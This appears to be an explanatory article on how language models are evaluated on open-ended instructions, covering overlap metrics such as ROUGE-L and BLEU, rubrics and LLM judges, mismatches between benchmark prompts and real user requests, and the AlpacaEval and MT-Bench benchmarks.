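# Evaluating Language Models on Open-Ended Instructions, and How Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets Are Built

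## Why open-ended instructions have no answer key

To evaluate a language model (a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece), researchers give it a fixed set of prompts and score its responses. The prompts, together with any correct answers or marking criteria, are called an evaluation set. For a long time, most prompts were questions with known answers, and researchers counted how many the model got right. But people who use language models as assistants ask for other things, such as an email, a holiday plan, an explanation of a lease, or advice about a quarrel. These requests are open-ended instructions, meaning that many different responses can satisfy them. Nobody can write out all the good responses in advance, so evaluators need another way to tell good responses from poor ones. They also have to decide which of the many things people might ask for belong in the set.

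Instruction tuning enables models to handle such requests. After its initial training, a model has learned to continue text, and it may well continue a request with another request. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) explains that these pairs come from human annotators or are generated synthetically, and that the model still learns by predicting the next fragment of text. An early paper on the method, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), tuned a model of 137 billion parameters on more than 60 existing language datasets reworded as instructions. The tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 test datasets. The tests were mostly conventional ones, such as reading comprehension, that already had answer keys.

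Current recipes begin with the same step at a much larger scale. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses 9.01 million samples for this step, then adds stages for reasoning, coding and tool use, and ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's preferences. The last stage is meant to shape "open-ended quality where no hard verifier exists". Developers therefore face the lack of an answer key during training, before anyone evaluates the model.

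### One right answer and many

A spam filter has two permitted outputs, and the labels on the test messages serve as its answer key. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, observes that once evaluators agree on the labels and the metric, any two of them will calculate the same accuracy from the same predictions. That figure can still be misleading if the labels are wrong or the test messages are unlike real mail.

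Some questions have many right answers and are still easy to mark. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example "Name three cities in Europe". Two perfect replies may have no city in common, but a marker can check both against an atlas. No such reference exists for "draft a reply to this complaint". The person asking may not know whether the reply should include an apology or a refund offer until they see a draft.

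Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, call a task ill-defined when its goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or inherently subjective, so that no fixed objective standard can determine success and evaluation requires interpretation or judgment. Such tasks can still have standards. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of systems that produce artifacts such as documents and designs, says open-endedness makes the criteria "incomplete, heterogeneous, and evolving rather than absent". For example, anyone would fault a reply that gets the customer's name wrong.

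Zhou and Shbita trace the failures of existing evaluations to three sources. The first is data coverage. A benchmark samples a narrow slice of what people ask, and developers then train on material in the same format, so a high score may not carry over to unfamiliar requests. The second is merging several qualities into a single score. When Zhou and Shbita had models turn written descriptions into sequence diagrams, adding examples to the prompt raised one small model's logic score from 67.71 to 80.58 but lowered its combined score, so anyone looking only at the combined score would have rejected the change. The third is variance in the LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' responses. On one benchmark, the same judge's scores for the same outputs varied by up to 2 percent across random seeds.

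Poor coverage and merged scores can also spoil a multiple-choice test. Judge variance arises only when there is no answer key, because an evaluator with a key doesn't need a judge.

### Exact match and ROUGE-L

The simplest way to use an answer key is to measure exact match, the share of responses that are identical to a reference answer, usually after minor cleanup. *SQuAD* (2016), a set of questions about short passages, ignores punctuation and articles and counts a response as correct if it matches any of several human answers. Even then, humans scored only 77.0 percent when one person's answers were compared with other people's, mostly because of inessential words ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough") rather than real disagreement. Exact match is useless for a whole email because every response will score zero.

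ROUGE-L is more forgiving. It finds the longest common subsequence of the response and the reference, that is, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that series by the length of the response gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The usual score combines the two as their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

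ROUGE-L = 2 × (longest common subsequence) / (words in response + words in reference).

Suppose the reference answer for an out-of-office message is "I am out of the office on Friday and will reply on Monday" (13 words), and a model writes "I am in the office on Friday and will reply on Monday" (12 words). The model's message wrongly says the sender will be in on Friday, but it shares 11 words with the reference, so its word-overlap score is (2 × 11) / (13 + 12), or 0.88.

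A second model writes "Thanks for your note; I'm away Friday and back Monday". Nobody would object to this message, which is arguably friendlier than the reference. But only three of its ten words ("Friday", "and" and "Monday") occur in the reference in that order, so it scores 6/23, about 0.26. (Software that splits "I'm" in two finds a fourth match and gives 0.33.) The formula counts every word equally, but here one small word reverses the meaning, while most of the others could be replaced without changing it.

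Good answers to real requests can differ in substance as well as wording. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an instruction that asks for a weekend activity, where the reference answer suggests sports. A response that recommends dinner with friends would score very low against that reference, though it is equally sensible.

### What more references can do

An obvious remedy is to collect more references. The standard procedure, which Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, write out as a formula, compares the response with every reference and keeps the best score:

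score(y, R) = max over r in R of d(y, r),

where y is the response, R the set of references and d the similarity measure. Add "I'm away Friday and back Monday" to the out-of-office set and the good message rises from 0.26 to 0.75. The wrong message stays at 0.88. Because the procedure takes a maximum, an extra reference can rescue a good response but can never lower the score of a bad one.

Gupta and colleagues tested the remedy on everyday dialogue. In one example, a caller reports a break-in to the emergency services. The reference reply is "When was this break-in?", but "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt or injured?" would do just as well. The researchers collected four extra replies for each context, then compared the automatic scores with human ratings of 500 responses. With a single reference, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the human ratings was 0.07, on a scale where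 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. With five references, it improved to 0.22, which is still weak.

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to find out how many references would be enough for translation, where the source text already fixes the meaning. Their annotators built networks of interchangeable phrases for 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words, and spent two hours or more on each. After the annotators' networks were merged, the median sentence had more than 20 billion English versions. Scores computed against these networks ranked five translation systems in the right order, while BLEU, a standard overlap measure, did not. Yet the networks still did not contain every independent human translation. On average, an independent translation needed edits amounting to 19 percent of its length for Arabic and 34 percent for Chinese to match anything in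 the network, although about half of those edits were trivial. A request for an email or a holiday plan does not fix the meaning of the answer, so the number of good answers must be even larger.

More recently, *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) took questions people had asked on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit and used all the direct human replies as references, with a median of 14 per question and a mean of 56. Five small open models scored between 17 and 22 percent on ROUGE-L, while answers to a different question scored about 12 percent. ROUGE-L can therefore be used to distinguish matching answers from mismatched ones, but it barely separates one model from another. Even these small differences may reflect length more than quality, since the two models with the highest scores also gave the shortest answers, averaging 12 and 15 words against 27 to 33 for the others.

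Word overlap with a strong reference does, however, seem to carry some information about quality. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU, which counts shared runs of one to four words, on 889 pairs of responses that users of a public comparison site had voted on. With five references written by other language models, BLEU picked the users' preferred response 74.2 percent of the time. Always choosing the longer response matched users' votes 65.1 percent of the time, and two reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, reached about 77 percent. Overlap is probably informative because a strong reference contains the right facts in a suitable format. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different. These results are evidence against the claim that word overlap is worthless for open-ended requests, but they give less reason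 to trust the score of a single response, since BLEU still disagreed with users on about one pair in four.

References may be more useful when a grader reads them. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared several automatic scores with human ratings on 200 instructions. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings. GPT-4 reached 0.68 when it judged with a reference answer and a description of each skill to be marked, and 0.52 without the reference. Many of the instructions came from datasets with definite answers, including mathematics problems, so the reference probably helped more than it would with an email.

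### Four ways to grade without a key

Without a key, evaluators have four main options, and they often combine them.

Evaluators can ask people to judge responses, usually through pairwise comparison, where a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, consider human graders more flexible and accurate than automatic metrics, but also slow, expensive and hard to reproduce.

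They can hand the same job to an LLM judge. This is far cheaper, though such judges have biases, for example towards longer responses.

Evaluators can write a programmatic check, which is code that tests one property of the response, such as whether it has at least 25 sentences or whether a program in it passes its tests. Everyone who runs the check gets the same result, but it works only for properties that code can decide.

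Evaluators can also write a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria, often weighted. A person or an LLM judge then checks one response at a time against those criteria. In some fields, working professionals write the criteria.

A rubric can still impose a single right answer if it requires every good response to have the same features. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests language models as tutors for students with challenging behaviour, avoids this by treating its criteria as alternatives. Each criterion describes an approach supported by evidence for the kind of student in question, and a response succeeds if it meets at least one. According to the paper, requiring several at once could favour broad, abstract advice over a reply that clearly applies one approach.

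A plain vote also doesn't record why a reader preferred one answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two answers to the question of how to get the smell out of gym shoes, one of two sentences and one with a list of seven tips. A reader in a hurry may prefer the short answer and a thorough reader the long one. *HELM Instruct* therefore had graders rate each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The graders were two groups of crowdworkers and two language models. Their ratings of individual responses agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.72, and they disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. GPT-4's ratings correlated with those of the two human groups at 0.66 and 0.56 for single responses, but at 0.85 and 0.90 when averaged over whole sets of prompts. These were judges from 2023, so the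 exact figures will have dated, but averaging still helps because it cancels a grader's random errors, though it leaves any consistent bias in place.

### Which prompts to ask, and how to grade the replies

Evaluators have to decide which prompts to ask and how to grade the replies, and solving one problem doesn't solve the other. Krishnappa and colleagues had prompts that real people had written and cared about, but their scores still could not rank five models. The 2021 instruction-tuning paper used mostly mechanical scoring, but its prompts were made by applying templates to research datasets, and hardly anyone would type them into an assistant.

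In practice, the choice of prompts has tended to go together with the choice of scoring method. Lou and colleagues divide the field into task-centric evaluation, which uses conventional tasks with labels and automatic metrics, and human-centric evaluation, which uses the kind of query a user would write and relies on human or LLM judgment. But evaluators can choose prompts and scoring methods separately. They can attach programmatic checks to real users' requests, or have experts write both the prompts and the rubric. Zhou and Shbita also treat the two separately, recommending prompts that vary in phrasing and instruction order as real requests do, and scores that report different kinds of failure separately.

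Writers use the term data-centric evaluation loosely, but it mainly means improving an evaluation by changing its data, such as the prompts, the people who write them, the criteria or the reference answers, while leaving the model and the scoring formula alone. Dreyer and Marcu made a data-centric diagnosis when they argued that the formulas behind the translation metrics were sound but the reference sets were too small. Chang and colleagues showed how much can depend on the data by changing the references while keeping the BLEU formula and the pairs of responses the same. With one reference per prompt from a very small model, BLEU agreed with human voters 60.9 percent of the time, which was worse than always picking the longer response. With one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement was over 72 percent.

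The term can also mean judging training data directly, rather than the model trained on it. *OpenDataArena* (2025) scores instruction-tuning datasets. Some of its measures, such as estimated complexity, use only the instruction. Others use both the instruction and the response, such as a reward model's quality score or the share of responses that a verification model flags as incorrect, irrelevant or failing to answer. But a training example that pairs "draft a reply to this complaint" with a reply has no answer key either, so scoring the reply still depends on a model's judgment of what a good reply is.

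## Standard task suites compared with what people actually ask

Researchers first tested whether models could follow instructions by rewording existing labelled datasets as instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* used this approach for its model, FLAN. A typical task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Natural Instructions, a large collection of such tasks, began with 61 tasks and grew to 1,616 in its second version. Developers also reported scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

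Standard task suites are no longer used to test instruction following. They are still relevant because some of their problems have come back in newer benchmarks.

*INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) kept five problem-solving benchmarks, including MMLU, with a total of 21,580 items, and added 221 items on human values and 200 writing prompts, such as a request for a memo advocating a new policy. ChatGPT graded the writing from 1 to 5 for relevance and coherence. Two models of the same size, both built on the older model T5, ranked in opposite orders on problem solving and writing relevance. Flan-T5, tuned on conventional tasks, averaged 50.8 percent on problem solving, against 45.3 percent for Flan-Alpaca, which was trained on instructions generated by GPT-3. But Flan-T5's writing scored only 2.58 for relevance, against 3.51 for Flan-Alpaca's. Asked to assess the view that ethics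 should not constrain scientific research, Flan-T5 produced two sentences about public protection and consent.

Even on conventional tasks, scores depended on familiar wording. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had 36 graduate students write new instructions for MMLU and for part of BIG-bench, another large suite. The new instructions asked for the same thing as the ones in the models' training data, but the five models lost between 2.2 and 5.6 points on average. The losses on MMLU were mostly under one point, probably because there are few ways to word a multiple-choice instruction. On one group of classification tasks, a small model fell from 32.1 to 16.4 percent. Across seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 even did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the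 right one. A suite that always uses the same wording cannot detect this weakness. These models were small by today's standards, and the size of the effect will have changed.

### What users of InstructGPT asked for

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a record of what customers typed, which the builders of task suites lacked. The prompts came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page where people could try early versions of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained on human feedback. The researchers kept at most 200 prompts per user, and contractors sorted them by type.

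| Type of request | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (for example, write a story) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering (from a supplied text) | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming together make up 57 percent of requests. Classification, closed question answering and extraction, the types most like a conventional labelled task, make up 8 percent. People trying out an early model on a developer's website are not typical of everyone who uses an assistant now, so the exact shares don't describe current use. The general pattern, that open-ended requests far outnumber those resembling labelled tasks, is more likely to still hold.

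The researchers then tested whether training on public task collections prepares a model for such requests. They tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on T0, a similar collection. Human raters compared responses from these two models and from InstructGPT with those of a baseline, a GPT-3 tuned on example responses that contractors had written. InstructGPT won 73.4 percent of its comparisons with the baseline, the FLAN version won 29.8 percent, and the T0 version won 26.8 percent.

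InstructGPT had the advantages of reinforcement learning from human preferences and of training prompts from the same service as the test prompts, though from different customers. Reinforcement learning can't explain why the FLAN and T0 versions lost to the baseline, because the baseline wasn't trained with it either. The baseline's advantage was its training examples, which were written for the kind of prompt people send. Raters who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the tastes of a few contractors.

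However, the model's scores on several public datasets, including SQuAD and a French-to-English translation test, fell below GPT-3's during reinforcement learning. A developer who watched only those datasets would have concluded that the model was getting worse, while the people rating its responses thought it was much better. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the drops in score by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in.

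### Where automatic scores agree with people

One advantage of conventional tasks is that machines can mark them cheaply. To test how reliable those marks are, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, took 300 items from Natural Instructions, 15 from each of 20 tasks. They translated the items into Swedish and collected responses from models tuned on English, Swedish or both. Three bilingual raters marked each response from 1 to 3, and the majority mark for correctness was the standard.

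They measured agreement by pairwise accuracy. For every pair of responses to a task, a scoring method gets credit if it puts them in the same order as the human raters, or if it and the raters both call a tie:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs.

Methods with fine-grained scores produce fewer ties than human raters do, so the researchers set a threshold for each method and treated score differences below it as ties. For ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, the threshold was 0.061 in English. Human raters gave both responses the same mark in about 56 percent of English pairs, so a method that called every pair a tie would have a pairwise accuracy of about 0.56 over all the English tasks.

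| Scoring method | English, short answers | English, long answers | Swedish, short answers | Swedish, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 with a reference answer | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 without a reference answer | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning to a reference) | 0.72 | 0.54 | – | – |

For short English answers, ROUGE-L does nearly as well as GPT-4 given a reference answer, at almost no cost. But when the permitted answers are "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A", any wrong label still scores 0.66, because two of its three words match. In Swedish, models sometimes answered with a synonym of the correct label, which ROUGE-L does not count as a match.

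Every method evaluates long answers poorly. ROUGE-L fails on titles because nobody can list all the good ones. GPT-4 with a reference was too strict when a good response differed from the reference. It could also be too lenient. When a task asked for a question to be reworded as much as possible, GPT-4 often gave full marks to a response that had changed little more than "bring" to "take". Without a reference, it was too lenient in general, agreeing with the raters on only 65 percent of the responses they had marked as wrong, compared with 88 percent when it had the reference.

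These results are less reassuring for open-ended requests than they might look. The human raters could also see the reference answers, so some of their agreement with GPT-4 may come from relying on the same text. The "long" answers were things like a title, a reworded question or a single sentence, all far shorter than an email or a holiday plan. Newer judges are presumably better than the GPT-4 of 2024, though Ye and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 performed best as a judge when given a reference answer.

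### Short requests for code

Coding benchmarks are marked objectively, by automatic tests that check whether the code works, but somebody still has to choose the prompts. In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) receives a bug report or feature request from GitHub, changes the code, and passes or fails the project's tests.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 1,229 problem statements from two of these benchmarks with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. They used only the first message of each session and had GPT-5.4 label the kinds of information in it. In 88 percent of the real requests, the developer gave only the problem, sometimes with an extra detail such as a link or a date. Only 7 percent of the benchmark problems were that sparse. The rest usually added information such as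 steps to reproduce a bug or the behaviour the writer wanted. Developers wrote 87 percent of the real requests casually, while 94 percent of the benchmark problems were formal.

The researchers then made several versions of 381 of the benchmark tasks, changing only the request and keeping the code and tests the same. This is data-centric evaluation in the sense used earlier. All seven models solved fewer tasks when the requests resembled real ones, with losses of 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and an average of 6.4. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second.

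Because the versions differ in known ways, Kim and colleagues could also work out what caused the losses. They removed one kind of information at a time and tested four of the models. Leaving the desired behaviour out of a bug report lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, and the loss was significant for every model. Leaving out the reproduction steps or the details of the user's software did not measurably lower scores. For feature requests, leaving out the reason for wanting the feature lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though only one model's loss was significant on its own. Rewriting a full report in casual language made no significant difference for any model.

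Part of the loss from leaving out the desired behaviour probably comes from tests that still require something the request no longer mentions. Suppose a developer writes that the server crashes on empty input. An agent could make the server return an error message or an empty result, and either might be fine, but the tests may accept only one. In practice, the developer could also look at the first attempt and explain what they wanted, which this single-turn evaluation doesn't allow. The evaluation also didn't include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, which may be better at guessing what a developer means.

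### Climate questions, Python and Go

Benchmark questions about climate change differ in subject matter from the questions people actually ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 6,000 climate queries, drawn from two public logs of chatbot conversations and a French question-answering service, with roughly 3,100 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark based on graduate textbooks. A language model labelled each question by topic, by what the user was trying to do, and by the form of answer expected. A question could have up to three labels of each kind, weighted by relevance. With three topics, for example, the main one counted for a half, the next for a third and the last for a sixth.

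Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of the real queries. Users asked much more about policy and the energy transition, which were almost absent from the benchmark. About 60 percent of the benchmark questions were fact lookups, some 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Users mostly expected paragraphs or lists, whereas most benchmark questions called for a value, a brief statement or a choice of option. The differences in purpose and form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, so a better balance of topics would not by itself remove them.

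ClimaQA is only one benchmark, and it is meant to test graduate-level science, so a high score doesn't show that a model can advise a town council on flood defences. Liu and colleagues also suggest a partial remedy, which is for benchmark writers to draw material from the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The topics in those reports match those of users' queries quite closely, with similarities of 0.82 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Benchmark writers would still have to ask for the kinds of help users want.

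Coverage can be uneven even within one skill. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for searching about 70,000 test items from more than 20 suites. The user describes a need in ordinary words. A language model writes a few example test items for it, the tool finds the existing items closest in meaning, and the same model filters out the obviously irrelevant ones. In searches for items on writing a function, a judge model rated 87 percent of the results relevant for Python, 74 percent for C++, 29 percent for Java and 10 percent for Go. Someone who picks a model for a Go project because of its "coding" score is therefore relying largely on evidence about other languages. The spread was smaller for stories, from 76 percent for fantasy to 52 percent for historical fiction.

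These percentages describe search results, not all test items, so they depend partly on how well the tool searches. But a plain keyword search showed the same trends. Ten practitioners also checked samples of the tool's results. For most types of query, their average ratings were close to the judge's, though they often disagreed about individual items.

A set of prompts that matched users' requests perfectly would still go out of date. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided a public log of chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by time, type of user and place. They trained small models on prompts from one part of the log and compared them, on prompts from another part, with otherwise identical models trained on matching prompts. The mismatched models lost 73 percent of these comparisons on average,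 which is a loss rate and not a 73 percent drop in quality. Prompts differed far more between places than between periods, so an evaluation set collected from one group of users may suit another group badly even when it is new.

### The same question in a chat window

Most people use a model through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, but evaluators mostly use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts to the model directly. A chatbot adds hidden instructions and other software between the user and the model, so the same prompt may get different responses through a chatbot and an API.

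In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and their chatbot interfaces. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks, including a shortened MMLU, to both within seconds of each other, and repeated everything five times. Each question went into a new chat with memory off. They also turned off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to search. All seven systems were more accurate through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The chatbots were also slightly less consistent when asked the same question again.

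Some gaps were much larger than the average. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API than in the chatbot. The chatbot did better in some other combinations of system and benchmark. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour by adding published versions of their hidden instructions to the API prompts. This made the API about as inconsistent as the chatbots, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

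The companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers in a chat window, so some of the gap may come from comparing different models. That would matter to someone studying the cause, but hardly to a customer, who gets whichever version the chatbot uses. A bigger limitation is that the study used benchmark questions, so it doesn't measure how much the quality of an email or a plan changes between the API and the chatbot.

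### Leaked test items

Any published test is also vulnerable to contamination, which happens when test items, or close paraphrases of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then answer correctly from memory, which raises its score without improving its ability. Old public suites are especially exposed because people copy their questions into web pages and other datasets. Contamination is different from training on a benchmark's format, where developers train a model on the same type of question but not on the actual test items.

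Contamination is probably not the main reason for the drop in scores on rewritten coding requests. The original bug reports and their fixes are public, so a model that recognized a report could reproduce the fix, and it might lose that advantage when someone rewrites the report. But when Kim and colleagues rewrote bug reports in casual language and kept all the information, the average success rate did not change. The rewritten versions did keep the original error messages and file names, which might be enough for a model to recognize them. Leaked fixes could also have raised the scores on both versions. Writing new prompts or keeping them private avoids most leaks, but private prompts are harder for outsiders to check.

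### What task suites can still predict

Defenders of task suites can argue that ability is fairly general, so a model that does well on exam questions will probably write a better complaint letter too. Some evidence supports this. Chia and colleagues found that performance was generally correlated across problem solving, writing and human values, despite exceptions like Flan-T5. In the coding study, the best model and the two worst were the same on the original problems and on realistic requests. The rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published success rates, is 0.89.

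API and chatbot rankings agree more when the models' scores are far apart. On a test of factual knowledge where the seven systems in Wang and colleagues' study scored from about 12 to 63 percent, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96. On MMLU, where all seven scored between about 92 and 96 percent, the correlation was 0.11. It was lower partly because chance can easily reverse a one-point difference. But people choosing a model are usually comparing close competitors, for which the ranking is least reliable.

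Even tests of what sounds like the same skill can disagree. Diddee and colleagues took use cases that already had a dedicated benchmark, retrieved relevant items from other suites, and ranked eight models on both. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Small samples of questions give unstable rankings anyway, so they subtracted the agreement they observed from the agreement that a random sample of the dedicated benchmark, of the same size, has with the whole:

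divergence = τ(random sample, whole benchmark) − τ(retrieved items, random sample).

A divergence near zero means the retrieved items rank the models about as well as a random sample would. Some use cases had divergences near zero, while others had large divergences or even reversed rankings. Models near the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom when the items asked them to complete a passage on the same subject. For "solving puzzles", one suite asked models to count coloured objects on a desk, while in another a user asked for help with a first crossword. Human checkers had judged the retrieved items at least partly relevant on average, so items on the same topic can still rank models differently.

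The claim about general ability therefore seems right when models differ greatly in strength, but weak when they are similar. It is hard to say how weak it is for writing among current models, because the direct comparison here dates from 2023 and relied on ChatGPT's marks for 200 prompts.

Task suites remain useful for narrower purposes. They are easy to repeat, so developers can run them after every round of training to see if a skill has got worse, as Ouyang and colleagues did with translation and reading comprehension. Where answers are short, even a crude score agrees well with human judgments. Task suites also suit products that perform a conventional task. A company that wants a model to sort support tickets should test it on labelled tickets, preferably its own.

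## AlpacaEval: 805 general prompts graded by a language model

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether users would prefer InstructGPT by paying people to compare responses to real requests. Few developers can afford to do that after every round of training. AlpacaEval, which researchers at Stanford released in 2023, uses an LLM judge instead. It has 805 prompts, and a model's score is its win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's response to one from a fixed reference model.

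### Five older sets in one

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled the prompts for *AlpacaFarm*, a system for testing training methods with simulated human feedback. They had a log of requests to a public demo of Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, but could not publish the log for privacy reasons, so they used it to guide how they combined five public test sets.

| Source of prompts | Number | Share of the set |
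|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, a study of model-generated training data | 252 | 31.3% |
| Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations | 188 | 23.4% |
| Koala, a chatbot | 156 | 19.4% |
| Anthropic's tests of helpfulness | 129 | 16.0% |
| Vicuna, a chatbot | 80 | 9.9% |

One prompt reads "I'm trying to teach myself to have nicer handwriting. Can you help?" Others ask for toys that encourage imaginative play, or for Martin Luther King's best-known speech as a rap song. To check the mixture, the researchers picked 200 requests from the demo by hand, excluding any that contained personal information, were unsafe or asked about the chatbot itself. They then scored 11 systems on both sets of prompts, and the win rates agreed closely (r² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). The same simulated judges graded both sets, so the agreement supports the choice of prompts but not the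 grading. The prompts are also fairly simple, need only one reply, and rarely concern law or medicine.

The largest group of prompts, 252 tasks, comes from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which had a model generate its own training instructions from 175 human-written examples. The researchers first tested the trained model on Super-NaturalInstructions, the larger second version of Natural Instructions, but thought that collection had too many classification tasks to show whether the model was useful in practice. Some of them therefore listed areas where people might want help, including email, social media, productivity tools, entertainment and programming, and wrote instructions for each area, with a sample output and, where needed, input text. They deliberately varied the length and format, so some tasks involve tables, code or equations. The tasks are based on the researchers'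 informed guesses about what users want rather than on recorded user requests.

These tasks were hard to grade because they required different kinds of expertise. An ordinary crowdworker can't easily tell whether a program is correct or whether an English sentence matches a formula in logic, so the people who wrote the tasks graded the responses themselves, on four levels from valid and satisfying to irrelevant or invalid. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. AlpacaEval kept the tasks but replaced these graders with a language model.

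### From two responses to a win rate

The model under test first answers all 805 prompts. The reference model's answers are already on file. For each prompt, the software puts the two responses in random order and asks the judge which is better. In the original version, the judge simply picks one. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the software reads the probability that the judge assigns to each choice, so a clear preference for the tested model might count as 0.95 and a near toss-up as 0.55. The win rate is the average over all the prompts:

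win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805,

where each p is the judge's preference for the tested model on one prompt. If the two responses are identical, each gets half a point.

A model's win rate depends on the reference model it is compared with. The original reference was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which GPT-4 beat 95.3 percent of the time, so better models had little room to score higher. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both reference and judge. A score of 50 percent means the judge rates the model and the reference equally, but it doesn't measure whether either one's answers are good.

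Grading with a language model is cheaper than paying people to do it. A run of AlpacaEval 2.0 costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, while Dubois, Li and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on the same number of prompts.

To test how well the judge could replace those crowdworkers, AlpacaEval's developers collected four human votes on each of about 650 pairs of responses. The original GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority 69.2 percent of the time, while a single crowdworker agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7 percent of the time. But a rule that always picks the longer response scored 62.2 percent. Chang and colleagues found a similar figure, 65.1 percent, for the same rule on another site's votes.

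GPT-4 can outscore a single crowdworker without having better judgment, because it is more consistent and one person's vote is a noisy guide to what most people think. GPT-4's most common verdict over repeated runs still differed from the most common human choice on 28.4 percent of the pairs. The human majority is also an imperfect standard because, according to AlpacaEval's documentation, crowdworkers often favour style over factual accuracy.

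### MT-Bench and the biases of LLM judges

Vicuna's developers had already used GPT-4 as a judge in a March 2023 blog post. Several of them then worked on the first systematic study of the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge either compares two models' responses or scores each response out of 10.

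The researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts on six models with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85 percent of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Both figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the responses swapped places. The 85 percent figure leaves out more than a third of the comparisons for these reasons. With them included, agreement was 66 percent between GPT-4 and humans and 63 percent between humans.

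Agreement also rose with the difference between the models, from about 70 percent for closely matched pairs to nearly 100 percent for the most unequal ones. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning, to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. Someone choosing between two current models should expect agreement closer to 70 percent.

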